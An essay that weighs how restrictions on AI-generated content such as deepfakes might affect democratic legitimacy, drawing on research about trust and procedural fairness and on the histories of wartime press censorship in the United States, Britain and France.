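# What restricting AI-generated content could cost democracies in legitimacy, judged by their record of wartime censorship

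## How restricting speech can cost a democracy legitimacy

Democratic governments have often restricted speech in wartime, usually arguing that false or revealing information would help the enemy. Some now restrict AI-generated content (text, images, audio or video that a generative AI system has made or substantially altered) for similar reasons, citing the safety of elections and of the nation. A restriction is any state rule that removes, blocks or punishes content or requires labels on it. Censorship is the narrower case in which the state prevents or punishes publication because of what the material contains. Critics of the new rules argue that governments will lose public confidence by imposing them and so damage what they set out to defend. What happened under wartime controls can help test that argument.

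Suppose that a week before an election, a video spreads in which a candidate appears to admit to taking bribes. The video is a deepfake, AI-generated footage that realistically shows a person saying or doing something they did not, and several democracies now have laws about such material. The election authority correctly identifies the video as fake and orders the platforms to remove it. Many voters are relieved, but others know only that officials had a damaging video removed, and they conclude that the government is hiding something. They can no longer easily watch the video and judge for themselves.

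The state may have lost only credibility with those voters. Credibility is whether people believe what a particular source tells them, in this case that the video was a fake. Or the state may have lost trust, the expectation that an institution will act competently and fairly, which researchers usually measure with survey questions. The most serious loss would be legitimacy, the public's belief that an institution has the right to make and enforce rules, including rules people dislike.

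A government can lose credibility without losing legitimacy. A citizen who hears on the wartime radio that the army has made a planned withdrawal may take it for a defeat, tell the neighbours so, and still report for duty, pay the new taxes and believe the government has the right to ask for both. The reverse can happen in an occupied town, where residents may believe the occupier's curfew notices but deny that the occupier has any right to impose a curfew. So evidence that people disbelieved official news, which is plentiful for most wars, does not by itself show that they withdrew their consent to the government that issued it.

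### Office-holders, institutions and fair procedure

The political scientist David Easton, writing mainly in the 1960s and 1970s, distinguished two kinds of support. Specific support is for the people in office and what they deliver, and it changes with events. Diffuse support is for the institutions and principles of the regime. Easton expected diffuse support to be more stable, because citizens build up a "reservoir of goodwill" that absorbs their disappointment with any one government. On this account, a clumsy removal order would make the responsible minister somewhat less popular but have little effect on support for parliament, courts and elections.

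In *The Underlying Structure of Political Support*, Menzner and Schweizer (2026) tested Easton's account of political support on a German panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly. The data covered about 34,000 respondents in 29 waves between October 2016 and October 2024. The results partly supported Easton's account. Satisfaction with the chancellor and the government fluctuated widely, especially during Covid and after the change of cabinet in 2021, while opposition to dictatorship and identification with Germany changed far less.

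There was less support for the idea that a reservoir of goodwill protects institutions. People who had been content over the previous three survey waves generally lost no less trust in institutions than others did when their opinion of the government dropped. A drop of one standard deviation (a measure of spread) in a person's satisfaction with the chancellor, relative to that person's usual level, predicted a drop of about 0.15 in their trust in parliament at the next measurement. The influence of trust in parliament on satisfaction with the chancellor was about a quarter as large. Changes in satisfaction with democracy were associated with later changes in opposition to dictatorship under Olaf Scholz, but not under Angela Merkel.

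All this evidence comes from one country, and it shows the order of events more clearly than what caused them. The survey questions about the deepest attitudes are also poor measures, since most people say they reject dictatorship, and Menzner and Schweizer allow that some respondents may be concealing their views. Still, the results suggest that annoyance over a restriction may spread beyond the ministry responsible for it.

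*Obeying the Law in America* (2001), by the psychologist Tom Tyler, argues that people accept decisions they dislike when they judge that officials reached them fairly. A restriction on speech could therefore damage legitimacy if people think officials imposed it unfairly. Tyler gives the example of traffic court in Chicago, where judges commonly dismissed the case of anyone who turned up, reasoning that coming to court was punishment enough. Defendants left with no fine and no record, but they were angry because they had wanted to present their evidence and hear a ruling.

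According to Tyler, four things usually matter most in these judgments. People want a say before the decision, neutral and consistent officials, respect for themselves and their rights, and a sense that the authorities have considered their needs and dealt honestly with them. For the deleted video, this means asking whether the person who posted it could object, whether officials would have acted as quickly for the other candidate, and whether anyone explained the decision.

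In Tyler's 1990 study, people's sense of legitimacy influenced their compliance with the law more than their estimate of the risk of punishment did, and their personal morality influenced it even more. Rules about speech depend heavily on voluntary compliance, because no democracy can watch everyone who forwards a video. *Public support for misinformation interventions depends on perceived fairness, effectiveness, and intrusiveness* (2025) finds that perceived fairness is one of three qualities that affect public support for present-day measures against false content.

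### From the rule to the inference

These findings suggest that restricting speech can damage a democracy's legitimacy in several steps. A government makes a rule, officials enforce it, citizens notice and infer a motive, and they may then attribute that motive to other institutions as well as the office that acted. The process can stop at any step before it does harm, which is one reason the same kind of rule can draw little attention in one country and cause a scandal in another.

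How a rule is made affects its legitimacy even before it is enforced. A statute that parliament debates openly gives citizens some of the voice that Tyler's defendants missed, while an overnight decree gives them none. Most people will then learn about the rule from how it is enforced. Few voters read the text of a law against deceptive videos, but many would hear about it if its first target were a comedian.

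How much legitimacy a government loses by restricting speech depends heavily on whether citizens notice, and much of what researchers know about this comes from autocracies. Talgatova (2026) reviews that work in *Information Control in Autocracies* and cites the political scientist Margaret Roberts's point that people must be aware of censorship before they can resist it. Talgatova adds that this may be why censors often pursue criticism of censorship as urgently as posts about collective action. The review covers only autocracies because motives, institutional constraints and justifications often differ in democracies. Awareness also differs greatly, because democracies publish their statutes, their courts hear appeals, and opposition politicians complain. Citizens will usually hear about a restriction, though often in the words of its opponents. If a democratic government does restrict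 speech in secret, it loses no legitimacy until the secret comes out, and citizens then learn of both the restriction and the concealment.

The motive that citizens infer for a restriction depends partly on who is in power. *Declining support for policing online falsities buttresses an executive order* (2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), reports that 70 per cent of Democrats in the United States supported federal action to restrict false information online in 2023, but only 58 per cent did in 2025. Among Republicans, the 2025 figure was 43 per cent. AEI, a conservative think tank whose commentary on the survey is hostile to such action, attributes the fall among Democrats to the fact that Joe Biden, a Democrat, was president in 2023. That is plausible, though two surveys cannot rule out other reasons. If it is right, many people judge a power over speech by who will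 use it, and a popular law may lose support when the government changes.

The language used to fight falsehood can also arouse suspicion. For *Public opinion about the fight against mis and disinformation*, the polling firm Verian asked a representative sample of French adults how often they see calling out disinformation as an attempt to shut down debate. Verian asked this because researchers have repeatedly studied public fear of misinformation but have paid much less attention to public opinion of the remedies.

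### Routes to loss, and the route to gain

Citizens can arrive at a damaging inference by four routes, and it helps to keep them apart because each harms something different.

Talgatova finds that state narratives lose influence when they no longer match what people experience, as in economic downturns and public health emergencies, and that contradictory or quickly changing messages can breed cynicism. The government's credibility suffers first, most sharply when it issues a false denial, for example if the election authority calls a video fake and a newspaper then establishes that it is genuine. Big Think reported on a survey experiment in China in which researchers studied this danger. They reasoned that a government's ability to label unwelcome claims as fake gives it power, and that people may stop granting it that power once they learn that a denial was untrue.

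Officials may use the rule against critics. If the prosecutions fall on the opposition, people will lose trust however accurate official statements are, because the authorities have failed Tyler's test of neutrality. Prosecutions may also affect people who are not prosecuted. Talgatova's research offers suggestive evidence that journalists who see colleagues suffer under repression become more cautious, even if they are not targeted themselves.

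When Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela declined to renew the broadcast licence of RCTV, the country's leading television channel, it stood to gain from the loss of a critical outlet and from friendlier coverage by competitors who feared the same treatment. Kronick and Marshall (2024), in *Collateral Censorship*, estimate that among voters without cable, who could no longer watch the channel, Chávez lost more votes to the backlash than he gained from their seeing less critical news. It is unclear how much of this backlash was a defence of press freedom, since RCTV was popular and some viewers may only have wanted their programmes back. A vote against Chávez is also, in Easton's terms, a withdrawal of specific support, and it does not show what those voters thought of the Venezuelan state. But the case does show that people can notice when a channel disappears and hold the government responsible.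 A slower risk is that once the state has absorbed the independent outlets, audiences have no other account to compare with its own, and the state alone is responsible for any errors.

People may come to doubt true content. Talgatova reports that human rights advocates fear deepfakes will erode trust in all content, including genuine content. Talgatova also cites Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who think the wider alarm about AI and mass manipulation is overblown because persuading large numbers of people is difficult by any means and the supply of information is already saturated. A restriction adds to whatever doubt exists, because each official warning that videos may be fake also gives people a reason to distrust real ones, including footage an election authority might use to defend its count. This harms the government as well as journalists, courts and anyone else who needs people to accept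 a recording as evidence.

However, people may credit a state that protects them. In *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*, Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009) use a definition of good government that requires it to be representative and accountable, and also effective, which includes being "capable of protecting the population from violence". A voter who believes that a foreign intelligence service made a fake video may think better of an authority that removes it and worse of one that leaves it up. A state can therefore also lose legitimacy by doing nothing, and the loss may be large in wartime, when the enemy is visible and the danger plain. The credit for acting depends on people believing that the threat is real and that the remedy works.

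A restriction can raise trust among some people while lowering it among others. If it reassures a third of the public and alienates another third, average trust may not change, and a researcher who looks only at the average will report that nothing happened. Such mixed reactions may explain some of the conflicting findings in research on autocracies, where, according to an earlier review quoted by Talgatova, "virtually every conceivable relationship has been found" between control and public response, from silence to backlash.

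### Why cause is hard to establish

Governments commonly gain support at the start of a war or crisis, and this "rally effect" usually fades. Suppose that 50 per cent of the public approve of a government before a war, 80 per cent in its first month, when censorship begins, and 50 per cent two years later. The 30-point fall is not enough to show that censorship reduced support, because approval could have followed the same curve with an entirely free press.

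Wartime defeats, shortages, casualties and corruption scandals each lower trust even without censorship. They also tend to coincide with censorship, because a government with more bad news has more to suppress. Low trust can also lead to censorship, since a government that has lost public confidence has a stronger motive to silence its critics. Finding strict censorship alongside low trust therefore doesn't establish that the censorship lowered trust.

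For earlier wars, there is also no polling on public trust in government. George Gallup began publishing national opinion polls in the United States only in 1935, and other countries followed later, so no survey measured how much the British or French trusted their governments in 1917.

Researchers have two main ways to establish cause when the data allow it. One is the survey experiment, in which the researcher randomly divides respondents into groups, gives each group a slightly different story, and asks everyone the same question. Since chance alone decided who heard which story, any difference in the answers larger than luck would produce must come from the differences between the stories.

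Tyler, in *Governing amid Diversity* (1994), used this method to test whether fair procedure matters for a remote institution such as the United States Congress as well as for the police officers and judges whom people meet in person. The political scientist James Gibson objected to earlier evidence because people who already regard a government as legitimate may therefore see its procedures as fair, so a correlation between the two does not show which came first. In the first experiment, 502 adults in the San Francisco Bay Area considered a congressional committee deciding on federal aid to hospitals that perform abortions. The story varied in whether the committee represented all points of view or mostly one side, whether it let people have a say, and which way it decided. This made eight versions, each heard by roughly sixty people if the groups were equal. Tyler tested whether a fair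 procedure would make people more willing to vote for members of Congress who had backed a policy those people opposed. From this experiment, a second one on job training for disadvantaged African Americans, and a survey, Tyler concluded that judgments about fair procedure do influence the legitimacy of a national institution.

The matter is not settled. In a similar telephone experiment, Jeffery Mondak varied the fairness of the Supreme Court's procedure and found no effect on the Court's legitimacy. Tyler also concedes that invented scenarios may lack realism. Hearing a two-minute story about censorship is very different from living under it for four years.

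The other method, which economists call difference-in-differences, compares change over time in two groups, only one of which a measure has affected. For example, support for a government might fall from 50 to 42 per cent in towns that lose a television channel, and from 50 to 47 per cent in towns that keep it. The three-point fall in the second group represents the effect of everything the towns have in common, such as the economy, the war and the fading of the rally effect. Subtracting it from the eight-point fall in the first group leaves five points that the researcher can attribute to the closure. The method assumes that support would have moved in parallel in the two groups without the closure, and critics usually challenge that assumption.

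This sort of comparison is possible in the Venezuelan case because some homes had cable and others did not. Cable subscribers may well have differed from other voters in income and politics. The method can handle those differences if they stayed constant, but not if the two groups were already drifting apart. The European Union's ban on Russian outlets allows a similar comparison in democracies, and *Censorship in Democracy* (2026) applies both methods to it.

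National censorship in a world war covered everyone at once, so there is almost no unaffected group to compare. The surviving evidence consists of testimony and behaviour, including diaries, letters, soldiers' newspapers, election results, strikes and the speeches of politicians who demanded repeal. These sources support some conclusions better than others. A diary entry mocking the morning's communiqué is good evidence that its writer had stopped believing the communiqués, but weak evidence of what the neighbours believed. It is even weaker evidence that the writer had stopped accepting the government's right to conscript people.

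## Censorship limited to military facts in the Second World War

Pollsters and government survey teams were already working in the United States and Britain when the United States entered the Second World War in December 1941, so this war left some of the survey evidence that is missing for earlier ones. The American government also tried an unusually mild form of control, the wartime restriction most likely to spare a democracy's legitimacy. Under this system, called voluntary censorship, the government published guidelines listing military facts it asked newspapers and radio stations to withhold, and left the decision to editors.

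### The Office of Censorship and its code

President Franklin Roosevelt set up the Office of Censorship on 19 December 1941, twelve days after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, and chose Byron Price, executive news editor of the Associated Press, to run it. Most of the Office's work was compulsory censorship, and *The War on Words* (McDaniel, 1972) puts the share at 99 per cent. Price had "absolute discretion" to censor any letter, cable, radio message or telephone call that crossed the country's borders, and anyone convicted of evading these controls faced up to ten years in prison, a $10,000 fine or both. At the peak, more than ten thousand postal staff handled over a million letters a day.

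Price had no such power over the press at home. Roosevelt authorised him only to coordinate what newspapers and broadcasters agreed to withhold. In January 1942 the Office issued one code of wartime practices for newspapers and another for broadcasters, and it revised both during the war.

In its eight-page *Code of Wartime Practices for American Broadcasters* (1943), the Office of Censorship asked stations not to disclose the movements, strength and equipment of military units; the identity, cargo and arrival times of ships; damage to docks, railways and war plants; production figures for particular weapons; or the movements of the president. It also asked them not to mention wind direction or barometric pressure, which could help an enemy plan an attack, and to refuse telephone music requests and drop street interviews, because an enemy agent might use either to pass a message. Each request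 lapsed if an "appropriate authority", usually the military command concerned, released the information.

An editor who was unsure about a story first asked a question printed in the code: is this information of value to the enemy? If the answer was still unclear, the editor could telephone the Office in Washington at any hour for a ruling. Editors could also appeal to the Office when another official made an unreasonable request, and Price's staff wished they would do so more often.

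*Informing the Public*, a chapter in an official American history of the wartime administration, lists ten principles that the Office's Press Division followed. The division would make requests only about war security, and only where it could show a real danger. It would leave editorial opinion alone, refuse to vouch for the truth of any story, and never keep from Americans what was already widely known abroad. It would also tell the public about every request it made, since secrecy would breed suspicion of both government and press. The Office did not always keep this last promise. In 1945 it sent editors and broadcasters a confidential note reminding them not to mention the president's movements.

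In *Journalism in Wartime*, a 1943 collection of essays by American journalists, Price explained why he preferred requests to orders. Two earlier attempts at voluntary censorship had gone wrong. In 1861 General George McClellan persuaded Washington newspapermen to agree to publish nothing that would help the enemy, but nobody had authority to rule on disputed points. The agreement collapsed, and the government turned to seizing telegraph lines and suppressing newspapers. In 1917 the Committee on Public Information ran both voluntary censorship and propaganda, so newspapers suspected its motives. It asked them to withhold a speech by the American ambassador in London that the British press had already printed. Roosevelt kept censorship and propaganda apart, and from June 1942 a separate Office of War Information handled official news.

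Price also had to satisfy both newspapers and the armed forces, since either could wreck the system. Newspapers would ignore the code if officials filled it with requests that merely suited the government. If newspapers ignored it, the armed forces would demand a compulsory law, which some of Roosevelt's senior aides had already urged him to adopt. Price therefore made agencies explain the danger to national security behind each request, and he left out any request they could not justify this way.

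Violating the code was not itself a crime, but the government could prosecute harmful disclosures under the Espionage Act of 1917. In 1942 the Justice Department took a *Chicago Tribune* story about the Battle of Midway to a grand jury, which declined to indict. Foreign-language broadcasters had much less freedom than other journalists, because the Office could take any of them off the air if it judged, from their scripts or past conduct, that they sympathised with the enemy.

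### From newsroom to ruling

In June 1942 a Japanese submarine fired about a dozen shells at Fort Stevens, an army post on the Oregon coast, and did no damage. Palmer Hoyt, publisher of the Portland *Oregonian*, described in *Journalism in Wartime* how his newspaper handled the story.

Don McLeod, who ran the city desk that night, first called the navy's public relations office in Seattle. After some debate, officers there decided that shells aimed at an army fort were the army's business. McLeod could not find a responsible army officer who would release the story. The managing editor, Robert Notson, then told him to write up the bare facts of the attack, which both men thought the code plainly allowed.

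Before the *Oregonian* could print the story, the Associated Press picked it up and sent it to San Francisco, where the agency's bureau submitted it to the army. The army asked the agency to hold the story. The *Oregonian* held it too, although the army had not asked the paper to. At about 3.30 in the morning the army changed its mind. The home-delivered edition had already gone to press, so the paper put out an extra.

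Notson later asked the Office of Censorship for a ruling. N. R. Howard, of its press section, replied that the code allowed newspapers to report the attack, but that once someone had submitted the story to the army's West Coast Command, the army's orders overrode the code. An editor who asked permission could therefore lose a right that a less careful editor would have kept. A day or two afterwards, a naval officer called Hoyt to complain that the navy had wanted to wait until it knew what the submarine was after. Hoyt remarked that the navy might never find out.

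### Officials who went beyond the code

The Office could ask newspapers to hold a story, but it could not make the army or navy release one. Any official who controlled information could censor it by refusing to give it out, and some did so to avoid embarrassment. Late in 1943 *Time* reported that the Defense Plant Corporation, a federal agency, had held up a *Tulsa Tribune* story about coal mining for five months. *Time* counted hundreds of similar cases.

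The most famous case involved General George Patton, who in August 1943 slapped a soldier suffering from "nerves" at a field hospital in Sicily, called him a coward and threatened him with a firing squad. The news spread quickly among the troops, but the American public did not read about it for months.

Accounts of the delay differ. General Dwight Eisenhower, the Allied commander, wrote that nobody had tried to suppress the story, but Time attributed the delay to an appeal by the army's high command in Africa. Price's assistant director, Theodore Koop, recalled that the army tried to stop the story even after it had reached the United States, and that the Office declined to rule against publication. Eisenhower and Time may both be right, because a general can keep a story out of the papers by appealing to friendly correspondents, without ordering anything. Relying on correspondents' consent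 was no safeguard here, since they could agree to withhold news of a scandal as readily as news of a convoy.

Price publicly warned editors against a "dangerous psychology of overcensorship". He blamed it on "a miscellany of volunteer firemen", meaning the security officers, war-plant press agents, government agencies and even a few chambers of commerce that had made themselves judges of what the public could know. He told editors that only his Office had the president's authority to ask them to withhold news. The Office would now also clear stories itself, so editors no longer had to wait for a reluctant commander to approve them.

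Price could hardly treat Roosevelt the same way. Because the code covered the president's movements, Roosevelt could keep almost any journey out of the papers. Tens of thousands of people saw him during a two-week tour of war factories in September 1942, yet newspapers printed almost nothing about it until he returned. He also used the rule to hide frequent weekends at his family estate. Washington reporters objected, and Price wrote privately that Roosevelt had "greatly abused" their cooperation.

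The Office itself went beyond military facts when it censored reports leaving the country. Raymond Clapper, a political columnist, had few complaints about the domestic rules, but he wrote in *Journalism in Wartime* that censors stopped British and Chinese correspondents from sending home some American comment on India that had already appeared in print. They also held back reports of lynchings and of some labour disputes. Americans could read all of this in their own newspapers, so the censors were protecting the country's reputation abroad rather than military secrets.

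The mail controls led to a scandal. In March 1944 Congressman John Coffee read to the House of Representatives from the private letters of Vivien Kellems, a manufacturer who had publicly attacked the government's tax policy. She had been writing to a German living in Argentina, and Coffee portrayed her as a tool of Nazi propaganda. The newspaper columnist Drew Pearson had already quoted the letters.

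The quotations almost certainly came from intercepts that the Office had shared with other agencies. Price told a Senate subcommittee that he believed one of those agencies was to blame, but the senators never found the culprit. Kellems was convinced that the administration was punishing her. McDaniel writes that Price had once found stacks of intercepted letters in unlocked State Department storerooms, after which he gave other agencies fewer. People who accepted that the government must open letters to catch spies had good reason to object when a politician used those letters against a critic of the government.

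### Britain's wider powers

British officials also called their press censorship voluntary, but the Defence Regulations made it a crime to publish anything that might be "directly or indirectly useful to the enemy". Price thought this wording could conceivably cover editorials as well as facts. The Ministry of Information's censors sent editors confidential guidance, known as Defence Notices, on subjects that needed care. Editors did not have to submit their copy before publication, but those who did and made the censor's changes were largely safe from prosecution. Price regarded the British method as a compromise between compulsion and consent.

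The Ministry, which handled both censorship and publicity, began badly. On 11 September 1939 the authorities let newspapers report that British troops had reached France, banned the story that night, sent police to seize the printed copies, and lifted the ban before morning. In July 1940 the Ministry launched the "Silent Column", a campaign urging people to silence rumour-mongers, while magistrates were convicting people for defeatist talk. People resented this so much that the prime minister, Winston Churchill, dropped the campaign within weeks. Brendan Bracken, the Ministry's fourth head, took charge in July 1941 and steadied the department.

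The government's two major disputes with newspapers were about opinion. In January 1941 the Home Secretary, Herbert Morrison, closed the *Daily Worker*, the Communist Party newspaper, which then opposed the war. He did so without a trial, under a regulation that let him ban any paper that systematically stirred up opposition to the war. He kept the ban until late summer 1942, more than a year after Germany invaded the Soviet Union and British Communists began to support the war.

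In March 1942 the *Daily Mirror*, a popular paper that often attacked the army's leadership, printed a cartoon of a torpedoed sailor on a raft, with a caption announcing a penny rise in the price of petrol. Ministers took it to mean that sailors were dying for oil companies' profits. Morrison summoned the paper's managers and warned them he could use the same regulation against the *Mirror*. Members of Parliament and rival newspapers protested, and he never carried out the threat.

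Neither paper had revealed a military fact, so neither case would have fallen under Price's code. But the American government did act against hostile opinion through other agencies. In 1942 the Post Office barred *Social Justice*, the magazine of the anti-Semitic priest Charles Coughlin, from the mails.

### What the public thought of the news

Americans doubted war news before their own government had any to censor. In September 1939, only 8 per cent told Gallup they were completely confident in news from England and France, and 1 per cent said the same of news from Germany.

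The American evidence for the war years is thin. *Informing the Public* cites confidential government surveys in which "a substantial minority" felt that they were getting too little information about military and naval events, but does not give the size of that minority. It also reports few public complaints about press and radio censorship. People may have blamed the army, the navy and the White House rather than the censors, or few may have known what the Office of Censorship did.

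The other American evidence is testimony, mostly from editors. Hoyt said in a wartime radio broadcast that the government lacked the public confidence it needed for victory, because it reported defeats badly and people often heard of them first from enemy broadcasts. The bombing of Tokyo in April 1942 is a good example. The War Department denied that it had lost a single airman, then admitted to captured men in stages, as Japan announced them, until the total reached eight. Erwin Canham, managing editor of the *Christian Science Monitor*, wrote that readers constantly told editors that editors must know a lot they did not print. According to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Lack of Information* (1943), even the Office of War Information's newspaper advisers charged that naval and military chiefs were keeping Americans inadequately informed.

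These men were in touch with the public, but they were also campaigning for the release of more news, and none of them offered a count. The praise for Price has a similar weakness. Truman (1946), in *Citation to Accompany the Award of the Medal for Merit*, credited him with "distinctive and complete success", and the American Civil Liberties Union said that he had "censored the press and made them like it". Both judged how well the press had cooperated, not whether readers trusted what they read.

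In Britain, the Ministry of Information collected better evidence and kept it secret. For the Ministry's *Public Attitude to News Presentation* (1942), interviewers questioned about 2,000 people between 30 April and 13 May 1942. About 65 per cent were satisfied with the BBC's news bulletins, 18 per cent were dissatisfied, and the rest were indifferent or had no wireless. Of the 369 dissatisfied people, 90 complained that the BBC held back the truth or did not tell all it could, which is under 5 per cent of the whole sample. Another 58 complained that the bulletins gave out more than they should. When asked whether they wanted more news about anything in particular, about 6 per cent of the sample said they wanted more "true or real" news.

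On 21 June 1942 the British garrison at Tobruk, in Libya, surrendered. In July the Ministry of Information asked its regional officers what people in their areas believed about official news, and it summarised the replies in *Official and Unofficial News* (1942). Nearly everyone thought that censors vetted all news. Five reports described a sharp fall in public regard for the news since the Libyan campaign and Tobruk. People had become cynical because the authorities had suppressed news that the enemy had already announced, and had sometimes confirmed it later. Some people also came to rely on enemy bulletins because of delays they blamed on the censors.

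The officers summarised conversations and had no random sample, so comparing the July findings with the May survey can't measure the effect of Tobruk. The Ministry's staff also noticed that the same cynicism had appeared before whenever the news was bad. Censorship may have made it worse by delaying news of the defeat, but the defeat alone would have produced some of it.

People generally thought the BBC was more reliable than the newspapers, whose reputation had suffered in the previous war, but also more slanted. Many saw it as a government mouthpiece that put good news first and might tell only half the truth. Several officers reported the view that official news was "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not always the whole truth".

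People who suggested improvements asked for bulletins that admitted defeats plainly and for some sign of how official each item was. One proposal was for every newspaper to carry the same column of official facts. These people had lost some confidence in the news, but their wish for clearer official statements suggests that they did not deny the government's right to issue it. The Ministry did not ask them about that right directly.

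### Narrow limits or a popular war?

One explanation for why American press censorship did little harm to the government's legitimacy is that the Office of Censorship kept to military facts and editors had agreed to the rules. The rival explanation is that most people supported the war and their side won, so they forgave a good deal.

Britain's experience favours the rival explanation. Its government had wider powers over the press and used them to restrict opinion, yet there is no sign that the public turned against the state. Voters did remove Churchill's government in July 1945, but they replaced it with the Labour Party, to which Morrison belonged. The limited evidence also suggests that confidence followed the fighting and people's own circumstances more closely than the rules on news. The Ministry of Information's *Home Morale and Public Opinion* (1942), a staff review of three months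 of findings, concluded that personal experience was the most important influence on most people's opinions.

But victory cannot fully explain why voluntary censorship ended better in the Second World War. The United States also won the First World War and used voluntary requests then, yet by Price's account that system ended in misunderstanding and irritation. The clearest differences in the second attempt were its narrower scope, quick rulings and separation from propaganda. However, this comparison covers only editors, and the earlier war was also more divisive at home.

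A second comparison, between restrictions within the same war, holds the war's popularity constant. Protests centred on restrictions that went beyond military secrecy, such as the Patton delay, the Kellems letters, the Silent Column and the threat to the *Mirror*. Clapper, writing about a single agency, objected little to its domestic code but strongly to its treatment of outgoing political comment. This is reasonable evidence that narrow limits reduced conflict with journalists and politicians. It is weaker evidence about the public, who often complained about delays, including some that were well within the limits. The navy waited five weeks to admit the loss of the aircraft carrier *Lexington* in 1942, and Time's *What Sense Censorship* argued that the wait was justified because the Japanese had probably not been sure that the ship had sunk. Even a legitimate delay like this leaves people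 wondering what else they have not been told.

Consent also seems unlikely to have reassured people who did not know about it. Only one of the British regional reports from July 1942 suggested that some of the public understood how free newspapers were to interpret the news. Most people assumed that the censor saw everything, and some thought the Ministry handed out all the news. No comparable survey shows whether Americans understood Price's system any better. If voluntary censorship did protect public trust, it probably did so indirectly. Editors who accepted the rules had less reason to campaign against them, and because the rules did not cover opinion, newspapers could attack officials who abused the rules.

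A democracy that censored narrowly while losing an unpopular war would be the hardest test of the rival explanation, but neither country was in that position. Britain did suffer heavy defeats in the first half of 1942, losing both Singapore and Tobruk. Belief in the news fell, and critics in the House of Commons forced a no-confidence vote on the direction of the war. They made their case in open debate, and Churchill won the vote on 2 July by 475 to 25.

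## Official news that hid the war in Britain and France, 1914–1918

Between 1914 and 1918, the British and French governments censored the press throughout and kept back bad news. Readers in both countries found that the war in their newspapers did not match the one soldiers described. Editors also printed a good deal of nonsense that no official had asked for, so the censors deserve only part of the blame for the distrust that followed. In 1942, many of the British people who thought newspapers less reliable than the BBC were remembering the previous war.

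### The Press Bureau and the D-notices

On 27 July 1914, eight days before Britain entered the war, a joint committee of officials and newspapermen asked editors not to mention the movements of warships, troops or aircraft. According to Encyclopaedia Britannica, this was the first official hint to the British press that war was coming. On 7 August Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, announced a Press Bureau. It released official news, censored articles that editors submitted, and sent editors confidential guidance called D-notices, which continued in the next war as Defence Notices. Government departments, chiefly the Admiralty and the War Office, asked for the notices, which eventually went to more than 2,100 editors. An editor who ignored one risked prosecution if the article also broke the Defence of the Realm regulations, Britain's wartime emergency rules.

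None of the notices tried to stop newspapers from judging a campaign or a commander, though historians long assumed that this system helped to deceive the public. *The Press Bureau, 'D' Notices, and Official Control* (Monger, 2021) classifies nearly all of the 747 notices by subject. The largest groups concerned the movements and speeches of prominent people (113 notices), military matters (97) and naval matters (97). Many others only cancelled or amended earlier notices. When the press accused the government in 1915 of leaving the army short of shells, the Bureau did not interfere.

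A minority of the Bureau's notices had little to do with security. In June 1915 it asked newspapers not to print pictures of European nurses tending Indian soldiers, and in 1917 not to describe anxious crowds sheltering from air raids in Underground stations. About ten times, it asked editors to keep quiet about strikes or pay negotiations. Newspaper owners protested in May 1917 that this was "inimical to the public interest", and in August the Bureau cancelled its restrictions on strike reporting.

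Monger's count is good evidence of what the Bureau asked editors to leave out. It can't show how much news the army never released or what the censors cut from articles. The Bureau also sent secret letters to favoured editors and explained some notices by telephone. Readers probably missed more news of the war because the army withheld it than because of D-notices.

### What readers learned in the first months

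French restrictions were broader. In *Press/Journalism (France)* (2014), an article in the scholarly encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, the historian Joëlle Beurier describes a law that parliament passed without debate on 5 August 1914. The law banned newspapers from publishing troop positions, losses, or anything that might have "a regrettable influence" on the mood of the army and the population. Legislators were thinking of August 1870, when, according to the encyclopedia, the Prussians learned of a French army's movements from the newspaper *Le Temps*, shortly before defeating that army at Sedan.

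French censors read newspaper pages before printing and struck out whatever they objected to, and papers often appeared with white spaces where the text had been. More than 400 censors worked for the press bureau in Paris during the war, and about 5,000 dealt with the regional press. Editors did not always obey. In the Toulouse region, they ignored a third of the censors' orders in 1916 and 1917.

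In August 1914 French readers believed that their armies were winning in Belgium and Alsace. On 17 August *L'Intransigeant* reported that German bullets went through the skin without tearing it. On 22 August about 27,000 French soldiers died, the French army's deadliest day. A week later the official communiqué placed the front between the Somme and the Vosges, so readers could see from a map that the Germans were well inside France. The government published no lists of the dead. Families usually learned of a death from the mayor, while the newspapers went on reporting light losses.

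British readers had a similar shock on 30 August, when *The Times* printed a report from Amiens by Arthur Moore, who had met the remnants of retreating British regiments. F. E. Smith, the politician who ran the Press Bureau, had approved the report and even added lines calling for reinforcements. The prime minister, H. H. Asquith, nevertheless criticised the newspaper in Parliament, and on 1 September the Bureau asked editors not to exaggerate losses. But the War Office did publish casualty lists, so readers could compare the cheerful reports with the names of the dead.

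At first the British army accredited no reporters at the front. Lord Kitchener, the war secretary, had Colonel Ernest Swinton write articles under the name "Eyewitness" instead. Headquarters in France censored them, and then Kitchener vetted them personally, according to Spartacus Educational's *War Office Press Bureau*.

The Bureau's most notorious attempt to hide a loss followed the sinking of the battleship *Audacious* in front of witnesses in October 1914. American newspapers reported the sinking, but in December the Bureau told British editors not to. The navy wanted secrecy because its fleet was then only slightly larger than Germany's, and conflicting reports might leave German commanders unsure whether the ship had gone down. The delay in announcing the loss of the *Lexington* in 1942 had a similar justification, but the Admiralty said nothing about the *Audacious* until after the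 armistice. Sir George Aston, a wartime intelligence officer and propagandist, later wrote that the deception "shook the confidence of the British public" in official announcements.

### Stuffing the skull

The French called inflated war news *bourrage de crâne*, literally "stuffing the skull". It ranged from empty remarks, such as saying that a retreating army stops gaining ground, to reports of daily victories with hardly any losses. Some journalists made up letters from soldiers because they had little other material. The army kept them away from the front lines until June 1917, and they depended on three military communiqués a day.

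Beurier finds that this style dominated the French press until 1915 and disappeared after the battle of Verdun in 1916. Soldiers did much to end it by sending newspapers their own accounts and photographs. From the spring of 1915 the illustrated weekly *Le Miroir* printed pictures of shattered landscapes and piled corpses. The censors rarely banned these pictures and worried more about images that suggested defeat, such as photographs of Russian deserters.

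By then many soldiers distrusted the press, although they still read it eagerly when it reached them. They also produced some 400 newspapers of their own, which together printed 75,000 to 132,000 copies a month in 1916. The army printed its own paper, the *Bulletin des Armées*, in huge numbers, but soldiers found it remote from their lives and did not read it. Most of the men who wrote trench newspapers were patriotic, and some were fiercely anti-German. They objected to civilians who described combat as an adventure.

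The satirical weekly *Le Canard enchaîné* made the same complaint on the home front. Its name means "the chained duck", and *canard* is also slang for a newspaper. The name played on *L'Homme enchaîné* ("the chained man"), a newspaper run by the politician Georges Clemenceau. He had renamed it from *L'Homme libre* ("the free man") after the censors suspended it for criticising the army's lack of preparation.

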